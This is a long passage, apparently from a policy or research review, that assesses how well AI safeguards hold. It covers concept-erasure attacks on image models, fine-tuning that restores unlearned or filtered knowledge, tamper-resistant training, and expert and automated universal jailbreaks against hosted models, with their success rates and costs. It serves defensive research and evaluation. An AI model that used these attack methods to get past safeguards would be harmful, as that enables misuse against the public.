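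A developer who erases concepts from a downloaded model therefore gets less protection from keeping the result private than one might expect. A company that trained its own image model from scratch would be better protected, since no closely related model would be public. M-ErasureBench has no test with an unrelated surrogate, so it doesn't measure this advantage.

The surrogate attacks also require the attacker to feed an embedding or an encoded picture into the erased model, although Weng and colleagues call them black-box because the attacker never sees the erased weights. An app that accepts only typed prompts doesn't allow this, so an attacker can use only adversarial prompts, which recovered 58%, 24% and 0%. Someone who has downloaded the erased model can feed it anything, but doesn't need a surrogate. The surrogate figures therefore matter for the narrower group of services that keep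 an erased model private but let customers supply their own embeddings or encoded pictures.

Image editing complicates this because the customer usually uploads an ordinary picture and the service encodes it. If the service uses its own erased model to do so, it reproduces the condition in which the objects came back more than 92% of the time, even though the customer has never seen the weights. Returning a photograph of a truck to the person who uploaded it does no harm, but changing the background of an intimate photograph might. M-ErasureBench covers only the ten everyday objects, and other kinds of content may behave differently.

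Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found large differences between concepts. They audited six erasure methods on 13 concepts, with full access to both the original and the erased model. They identified which internal signals in the original model responded to a concept, then added those signals to the erased model as it generated images, without changing the prompt or the weights. Bicycles came back in at least 81% of images for every method, and nudity in 48% to 77%. Monet's style never came back, and Pikachu came back in at most 25% of images. Matched random signals rarely had any effect.

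The split was imperfect, since the style of the painter Georges Seurat returned in 55% to 94% of pictures. Shi and colleagues warn that the attack may itself add the concept it seems to recover, as signals inserted into language models may do. Failure to recover a style or character shows only that this intervention failed.

### Stronger erasure in 2026

Newer methods resist attack better than ESD (2023) and UCE (2024). *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) compared several on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing nudity. It tested them with two attacks that use the erased model's weights, one to compute the wording of a prompt and the other to learn an embedding. The last column of the table measures how far pictures of unrelated things drifted from the original model's, so lower is better.

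| Method | Text computed from the weights | Learned embedding | Drift in unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.9 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.1 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.5 |
| Push–pull anchoring | 83% | 20% | 1.4 |

STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then erases those too. It resisted both attacks, which shows that an attacker who can read the weights but only choose the input is not guaranteed to succeed. However, it changed the model's other pictures about ten times as much as ESD did. DUO, which trains the model to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones, almost completely stopped the learned embeddings and changed other pictures much less than STEREO, but computed text still succeeded nearly half the time. Chatthee and colleagues' own push–pull method limits how far each concept may move inside the model. It preserved other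 pictures best but remained vulnerable to computed text.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, so that a prompt for nudity produces nearly the same embeddings as a harmless version of the prompt. Across three sets of adversarial prompts, the average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 92.6% without erasure, 43.4% with UCE, 32.6% with ESD and 1.1% with TEA. In a separate test, prompts computed from the weights succeeded against TEA 4% of the time.

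TEA alters the model's encoder but does not change the part that draws images. This hardly matters for a service that accepts only text prompts, because every request has to pass through the altered encoder. If the model is published, however, the protection lasts only as long as the user keeps that encoder, because the rest of the model can still draw the concept. Farashah and colleagues leave open how well TEA resists attackers who retrain the model.

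All of these methods would look weaker against an attacker who changes the weights. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few samples restored erased concepts, much as brief fine-tuning restored biology knowledge to the Llama models. Even without changing the weights, an attacker may be able to learn which concepts the developer removed by comparing the erased model's weights with the public original's, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*.

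### Rectified-flow models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is several generations old. Newer open models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use rectified flow, in which the network learns a velocity (the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move towards a clean one) instead of estimating noise. These models also process text and picture together in the same layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that ESD and UCE change. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), older methods therefore remove concepts from these models only partially.

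Some erased concepts still appear in response to plain prompts. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports tests on FLUX in which each method had to erase three objects at once. ESD left them in 0% to 68% of pictures, depending on the objects. The paper's own method, which needs no retraining, left them in at most 7%. In a small test of three concepts on FLUX, Chatthee and colleagues found that UCE still produced the erased concept a third of the time. ESD removed it completely but damaged the model's other pictures about six times as much as their own method did.

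Adversarial prompts are less effective against the newer models, partly for reasons unrelated to erasure. The prompts that Farashah and colleagues used succeeded on 92.6% of attempts against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on only 42.8% against the original Stable Diffusion 3.5. TEA reduced the second figure to 7.5%. DES, a rival method that also retrains the text encoder, reduced it only to 24.9%, although it had been almost as good as TEA on the older model, where the prompts succeeded 1.2% of the time. A good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a poor predictor of how well a method will work on the models people now use.

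The gap between query-only and weight-access attacks may be even wider on rectified-flow models such as FLUX. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that prompt attacks designed for older models transfer poorly to FLUX, while retraining a small part of its weights often restores the suppressed concepts. M-ErasureBench's matched comparison of erased and public weights covers only the older models, so it is still unknown how well a public relative would substitute for a private FLUX model.

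### Defences that run while the picture forms

A developer can also leave the weights as they are and intervene each time the model draws. Weng and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, called IRECE, for models that have already undergone erasure. Partway through the drawing, it uses the cross-attention layers to find the regions of the picture most closely linked to the erased object, and replaces those regions with fresh noise:

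$$x_t^* = (1-M)\odot x_t + M\odot\xi$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the suspect regions and 0 elsewhere, $\xi$ is random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies two pictures point by point. The model then continues from $x_t^*$ and fills the suspect regions with something else.

IRECE lowered the rate against pictures encoded with the erased model from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Despite these large improvements, the attack still recovered about 12% of what ESD had suppressed, 46% for UCE and 34% for Receler. Automobiles were again the hardest case, coming back in 63% to 82% of pictures even with IRECE.

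Semantic Surgery, from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, acts before the drawing starts. It estimates how strongly the embedded prompt expresses an unwanted concept, and subtracts that much of it:

$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,(e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\varnothing})$$

Here $e$ is the prompt's embedding and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The estimate $\hat\rho$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed from the angle between the prompt and the concept, so a prompt unrelated to the concept is left unchanged. An optional second stage checks the finished picture and repeats the subtraction more thoroughly if the concept still appears.

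Xiong and colleagues tested the ten objects used in M-ErasureBench and found the erased object in 1.5% of pictures from plain prompts and 2.0% from paraphrased ones. Receler's figures were 2.5% and 10.0%, and UCE's were 2.3% and 28.2%. UCE's 2.3% is far below the 18.5% that Weng and colleagues measured, probably because the two teams used different prompts and detectors. UCE's jump from 2.3% to 28.2% shows how much a test can miss if it uses only plain prompts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of fixed prompt sets in general.

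Semantic Surgery also let through only four of 380 adversarial prompts (1.05%), and none of the prompts that Xiong and colleagues computed with access to the weights. These robustness tests used text prompts. If the input were an encoded picture with an empty prompt, the method would have no concept to subtract. The check on the finished picture might not help much either, because it responds by changing the text again.

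Both defences are part of the software that surrounds the model, and so is *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), a newer method that adjusts its strength at every step of image generation. Users of a downloaded model can switch such defences off, as Grebe and colleagues note, just as they can leave out a classifier. For much the same reason, Chatthee and colleagues excluded methods that rely on detachable modules from their comparison.

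In the "white-box" tests of IRECE and Semantic Surgery, the attacker used the weights to prepare an input, but then sent it through software with the defence still running. The results therefore describe an attacker who has obtained a service's weights but still uses the service. They are weak evidence about someone who runs the model at home, where the underlying rates of 90% or more would apply again. On a service, the operator decides which steps run and which inputs to accept. Refusing embeddings and encoded pictures from customers would block the surrogate attacks without any change to the model.

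## Safeguards meant to hold after the weights are released

A developer's classifiers, usage rules and monitoring don't come with a downloaded model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Brief fine-tuning undid almost all of the safety training and unlearning in the Llama experiments. Researchers have tried to make safeguards last longer in two ways. They leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or they use tamper-resistant training, which simulates attacks on the weights and adjusts the model to make those attacks less effective.

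How strong the protection must be depends on what the developer wants to keep from users. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression is enough for copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge requires a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. A model trained from scratch on filtered data meets this standard for the documents that the filter catches, because it never saw them.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

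Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, which is why a single step of training on harmless biology papers brought back so much of it in the Llama models. If the main training run never included the material, an attacker needs the material and enough training to teach the model the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents on hazardous biology, using 550 billion tokens for each.

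The stronger of two filters used a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. It removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

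Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test from the Llama experiments. The team therefore first dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking (listed as RR in the Llama experiments).

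Filtering had a clear advantage once the team attacked the weights by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant as the best models protected after training. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

The difference between ignorance and suppression is clearest in a second test, where fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Such text can disturb a mechanism that hides knowledge, but it can't supply the specialist knowledge the filtered models never learned.

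Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong as a general claim, because further training on the right material can teach a model what the filter left out. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same 10,000 training steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the performance lost to filtering.

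O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. But their models were weaker than other open models of the same size and had no chat training. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, which may have had effects that standard tests don't detect.

The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, to go further than keeping them ignorant. The models then learned real biology slightly more slowly when attackers tried to teach it to them, but the false training often raised their test scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

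### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. Models with circuit breaking failed even when the abstract gave them the answer. Combining the two methods therefore defended against more kinds of attack, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

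O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can look up the right document may gain little from having a model read it to them. This argument is most convincing for single facts. A capable model might still help by connecting many documents or finding mistakes in a plan, which multiple-choice questions about one abstract don't test.

The same weakness can be useful when the weights are private. A developer could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only for trusted users. Filtering also gives a private model some protection if an attacker gets past its classifiers, because the model has less to reveal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also tested filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by 33%, measured relative to chance,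 while preserving useful abilities.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to get two levels of access from one training run. The developer confines hazardous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, then removes those weights from the public version. Trusted users can have the complete model, whereas filtering produces only a model without that knowledge.

### Filtering facts and filtering behaviour

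Filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained without toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can learn to be abusive or comply with harmful requests from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge.

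*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later study of fine-tuning data, supports the same conclusion. It examined unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini had picked up from example replies written by another model. For two of these behaviours, having a different model write a small set of the replies removed the behaviour, but deleting those replies did not, evidently because the remaining examples were enough to produce it. A developer who publishes a model can therefore expect filtering to limit what the model knows, but not to make its refusals last.

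### The protein-model test of October 2026

Many specialised biological models are open, and their main safeguard is filtering of the pretraining data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish the weights. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the filtered models still contained some worrying signals.

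Neither point shows how much a filter achieves, because that requires comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without one. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, trained models with and without filters. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights and used the design of ESM-2, a family of protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as a language model predicts words. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the data.

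Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. On one test, going from the smallest model to the largest improved filtered models 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. So the effect of filtering on viral proteins grew with model size.

Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored the lost performance almost completely. The table shows the computation and money needed for full recovery on the sequence-prediction test, in the group of proteins that took longest to recover. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations. The share of the original training computation is based on the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token, and the costs are based on an assumed price of $4 an hour for a high-end chip.

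| Size of model | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Share of original training | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

The cost of the attack rose faster than the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it only to several thousand dollars. The exact trend is uncertain because they trained only one model per setting and tested a single design. Their tests also measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Other attacks might be cheaper than the one they tried.

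### Why the two results look different

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a durable safeguard, but the protein study concludes that it isn't. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team judged durability. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with defences that fail after a few hundred steps at most, and by that standard withstanding 10,000 steps is a large improvement. Maiwald and colleagues looked at how much an attacker would have to pay. They estimated that one *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100, which is close to their figure for the largest protein model.

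The 3-billion-weight protein model took around a billion tokens of training to recover fully from filtering, over three times as many as the whole *Deep Ignorance* attack. The comparison is rough, because a token in a protein sequence carries much less information than a word does, but it gives no reason to think that filtering is inherently weaker in protein models.

The main difference is in the data an attacker needs. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public and in a form that a model can learn from, so Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing them. Hazardous knowledge in ordinary language is scattered across technical literature, and someone has to recognise which parts matter. O'Brien and colleagues regard assembling a collection of it as the likely bottleneck, though they used a ready-made one for their attacks. Its creators reported spending over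 $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training works on existing weights, so developers can apply it to a finished model, unlike filtering, which has to happen before the main training run. It aims to keep the model safe after an attacker has fine-tuned it, while leaving it useful for everything else. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced the TAR method, which is meant to produce safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

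Qi, Wei and colleagues soon disputed these results in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They examined several such defences, including TAR, and warned against relying on them in their current state. They showed that an evaluation can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is, because a defence may survive the attacks its developers tried but fail after a modest change of settings. TAR was among the methods that performed poorly. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar gap across the field, with developers often reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps while outside testers find that the best methods last only several hundred.

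One reason is the cost of rehearsal. TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the weights, so long attacks are too expensive to include, and a model that has rehearsed only short attacks may fail against a longer one. The strongest new method of 2026 appears to be PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates one long attack, records the total change $\delta$ that the attack made to the weights $\theta$, and reuses that change for many updates. Each update tries to make this sum smaller:

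$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model is likely to give safe replies to harmful requests. The first term computes it with the attack's change $\delta$ added to the weights and the second without, so the model has to be safe in both states. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. As the weights are updated, $\delta$ stops matching what an attack would do to them, and the method simulates a new attack. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that simulating too short an attack does more harm than reusing an old one for a limited time.

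The main experiments fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on three sets of harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards, averaged over three standard tests.

| Training before the attack | First set of examples | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51% | 56% | 57% |
| Booster, an earlier defence | 55% | 58% | 58% |
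| TAR | 88% | 85% | 89% |
| PATCHER | 21% | 35% | 48% |

PATCHER did best in every case, while TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. The paper's headline result, a reduction of 53% to 68% relative to the next best method, comes from the first set of examples, where PATCHER was most effective. With the third set, harmful requests still succeeded 71% of the time on one test, compared with 76% after ordinary safety training. An attacker can choose the examples, so the worst case matters more than the average.

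These results also come from the developers' own tests, and outside testers have repeatedly overturned such results. Resistance to fine-tuning is only part of the problem, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without retraining it.

### What it costs to undo a safeguard

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of the effort an attack requires. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Requiring ten times as many steps may therefore stop hardly anyone. A safeguard that forces the attacker to find scarce data or learn a new skill can stop far more people, even if the computing costs only $50.

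Lack of skill is a barrier for some groups today, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some of them may be unable to fine-tune a language model at all. This barrier may not last, because AI agents can now do much of the programming. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether these agents can also reproduce specialised models.

The need for training data may be a stronger barrier for language models. O'Brien and colleagues think a useful dataset could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured how good the dataset has to be. A smaller or messier one might restore enough knowledge to be dangerous, and material more hazardous than the harmless stand-in the researchers used might be much harder to obtain.

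Only one group has to pay to restore a missing ability, because it can publish the altered weights for others to download. A cost of $50,000 would stop most individuals acting alone, but it would not protect a popular model for long if a well-funded group wanted to share its work. The delay may still be useful if it gives others time to prepare.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data of protein models may also require controlling access to the models or to data that would restore the removed ability. Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, performance fell mainly on those groups, and the models did not compensate by generalising from the others. But restrictions can't withdraw sequences that are already public, so they would be most useful for data that researchers have not yet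 released.

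## Expert attacks on deployed models

Attacks on company-hosted models show how much private weights, and the classifiers and monitoring they allow, slow a skilled attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. The Institute's red team posed as malicious users, tried to get answers that the companies' policies forbid, and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, even though jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse.

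Keeping the weights private therefore did not prevent any of these attacks, but the effort they took ranged from a few minutes to most of a working day.

### Minutes for some systems, hours for others

The red team compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%. The Institute credits the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring and a greater effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

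Three other comparisons show how uneven this progress was. The times come from the charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the red team. The ratios are calculated from those times.

| What the testers compared | Faster to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
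| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The last row explains why the written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed systems. That comparison uses the five hours needed to break a well-defended closed model. The closed model from the less careful company took 30 minutes, only one and a half times as long as the open one. Outside biological misuse, a closed model took 10 minutes, half as long as the open model. The Institute notes that open models took about as long to break as closed ones from less careful companies or in less protected subjects.

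The 15-fold figure therefore compares a published model with one of the best-defended services, which differ in much more than access. To isolate the effect of private weights, testers would have to attack the same model both as a download and as a service. The Institute doesn't specify whether its testers altered the open model's weights or only wrote prompts for it, so it may be possible to break the model in less than 20 minutes.

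The comparison does show that a company can keep its weights private and still have a model about as easy to break as a published one. According to the Institute, how hard a model is to break usually depends on how much the company has invested in building and testing its defences, and on which systems it chooses to protect. Some companies' defences cover only certain subjects, because a classifier trained to catch biological misuse may not detect anything else. Even within a protected subject, the testers found some harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

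### What expert hours measure

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", but it measures the work of finding an attack, which a success rate leaves out. Attack success rates on the two systems released six months apart were similar, at 98% and 89%, so on those figures alone the second would look hardly any safer.

A simple formula separates the two quantities. Suppose an attacker spends $T$ minutes finding a universal jailbreak, then $c$ minutes on each attempt to use it, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Getting $n$ answers then takes, on average,

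$$\text{total time} = T + \frac{n\,c}{p}$$

If each attempt takes one minute and the reported success rates are the values of $p$, a person who wants a single answer needs about 11 minutes for the first system and 421 for the second, a 38-fold difference. A person who wants 1,000 answers needs about 17 hours for the first system and 26 for the second, which is only about 1.5 times as long. Time to first success matters most for someone with a few questions, and success rate matters more as the number of questions grows.

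Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, $T$ falls to almost nothing for everyone who reads the post. Patching the jailbreak on a hosted service raises $T$ again.

Attack times also depend partly on luck. If an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally well-defended models would differ tenfold or more in about 18% of comparisons, and fortyfold or more in about 5%. Real searches are less random because experts start with attacks that have worked before. Even so, a tenfold gap based on one search per model is modest evidence that one model is better defended, and the exact ratios in the table deserve little weight.

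Hours of testing are also hard to compare between groups. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers. That total combines the hours of many participants, whereas the seven hours in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* are for specialists who break models professionally. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

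Davies said that the red team responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so a defence that took seven hours to break in 2025 was probably stronger than one that took seven hours in 2023. Compliance, however long it takes to obtain, is only a proxy for danger, because it doesn't show whether a novice could follow the answer.

### What a host can do after release

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), by the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes safeguards in the model (filtering the training data and training the finished model) from safeguards in its deployment (monitoring and access control). Safeguards in the model go wherever the weights go, but monitoring and access control work only on a hosted service, where the developer can screen requests, ban users and patch weaknesses.

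In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and helped the companies fix them. It is less clear how long such fixes last. In spring 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious computer-security request OpenAI supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

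The next model, GPT-5.6, went through a similar cycle, according to the security vendor Penligent's description of the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies it). The Institute found universal jailbreaks for computer-security requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks held up over long tasks in which the model used software tools, and they did not seem to reduce its skill. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

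These cases suggest that patching makes attacks harder but does not end them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) similarly found that attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

The value of banning users is harder to judge, because tests often exclude bans. In February 2026 the Institute reported an automated query-only attack that succeeded against the classifiers protecting some of the best-defended models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack required hundreds of thousands of queries, and the classifiers flagged many of them. The Institute used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

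For this reason the Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, as well as judging each one separately. Both companies have added defences against this particular attack. The Institute also reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Developing the attack therefore takes much more effort than the low cost of running it suggests.

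Bans and traffic monitoring make it harder to search for an attack, but they help much less against one that has already been found. Somebody who copies a jailbreak that works may need only a few requests, so the host has little to notice. A determined attacker may also open new accounts or divide the requests among several people. The Institute's tests don't establish how effective these tactics would be. The test conditions also don't always match the public service, because the Institute's testers sometimes receive a model before release or with different safeguards.

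A defence can be worth having even if it eventually fails. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable services delay the time when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others more time to prepare.

### The same query-only attacks on hosted and local models

The Institute's red team chose its attacks to suit each target. In a review of prompt security last revised in 2026, Hong and colleagues compared hosted and published models more fairly by testing both with the same attacks. They sent 100 harmful requests to 11 models, first as plain questions and then reworked by each of 16 query-only attacks. They reached six of the models through an API, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The other five were small open models that they ran themselves, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

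| Average share of requests | Six models reached through an API | Five open models run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer before any attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Safe before, harmful under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful before, safe under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

Apart from rounding, the bottom row is the first row plus the second minus the third. Under attack, the hosted models gave harmful answers 26.5% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the other group, but they had also started from a much lower rate. The attacks produced new harmful answers about equally often in both groups, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points that is well within the statistical uncertainty.

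The third row shows that attacks on the open models often turned a harmful answer into a harmless one, because the reworked request was too convoluted for a small model to follow. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% of the reworked ones. This drop doesn't make the model safer, since a user could have made the plain request instead.

Hong and colleagues don't attribute the differences to access alone, because the two groups also differ in size, safety training and the policies of the companies that serve them. The hosted group includes some of the most advanced models available at the time, while most of the open models have 6 to 8 billion weights. The experiment could not show whether a large open model with careful safety training would have done as well as the hosted ones.

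DeepSeek-V3, one of the six models tested through an API, has public weights, which further complicates the grouping. It also had the highest rate of harmful answers under attack in its group, 49.2%. Moving it to the public-weights group changes the rates under attack to 22.0% for models with private weights and 38.9% for those with public weights. The rates of newly harmful answers become 17.1% and 23.8%, which no longer look so similar.

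The similarity also comes partly from how the researchers counted. An attack can produce a new harmful answer only where the model's first answer was safe, and the hosted models had given safe answers to about 90% of the requests, compared with 64% for the open models. Attacks overturned about 23% of the hosted models' safe answers and 33% of the open models'. The hosted models' safeguards were therefore somewhat harder to break, although that may be due to better training as much as to anything a host adds.

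Differences between private models were far larger than the gap between the two groups. On average, attacks drew harmful answers 4.7% of the time from GPT-5.2 and 38.9% of the time from the older GPT-4.1, though OpenAI keeps the weights of both private. These averages also make the best models look safer than they are, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. The most effective attack succeeded 41.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 94% of the time against GPT-4.1.

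One part of the study keeps the model fixed while changing the access. Hong and colleagues attacked the five open models again with four methods that compute the attack text from the weights. The average rate of harmful answers was about 42%, compared with 37% for the query-only attacks. The rate of newly harmful answers was 22.5%, compared with 21.2%. The best weight-based method beat the best query-only method on four of the five models, usually by around 10 percentage points.

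Reading the weights gave attackers only a small advantage in Hong and colleagues' study, but in Diamant and colleagues' tests on unlearned Llama models it often determined whether attackers recovered most of the knowledge or none. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues tested refusal, which is easier to overcome with well-chosen wording than unlearning is. They did not test attacks that change the weights, which are the strongest use of weight access, or attacks that take more than one message, although human testers do best in long conversations.

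### Four private models tested in July 2026

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) later compared four leading private models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, working with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI risks. They tested the models on 360 harmful requests about five kinds of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer-security. They built their attacks by combining known techniques and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

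The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They then estimated how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
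| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

All four companies keep their weights private, yet the cost of breaking their models differed by a factor of more than 200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that breaking Grok 4.5 for computer-security requests alone cost $24. The attacks on the weaker models were of known types that other companies could already defend against. Keeping weights private evidently can't explain why two of these models withstood attack and two did not.

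Expertise made a large difference against the models that failed. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks succeeded most in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert had mostly found better ways to exploit the same weak points.

The zeros for the other two models don't rule out universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues had over 100 million combinations to draw from, and finding no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified, while wrongly flagging only 2% of the harmless ones, so the counts for all four models are more likely to be too low than too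 high.

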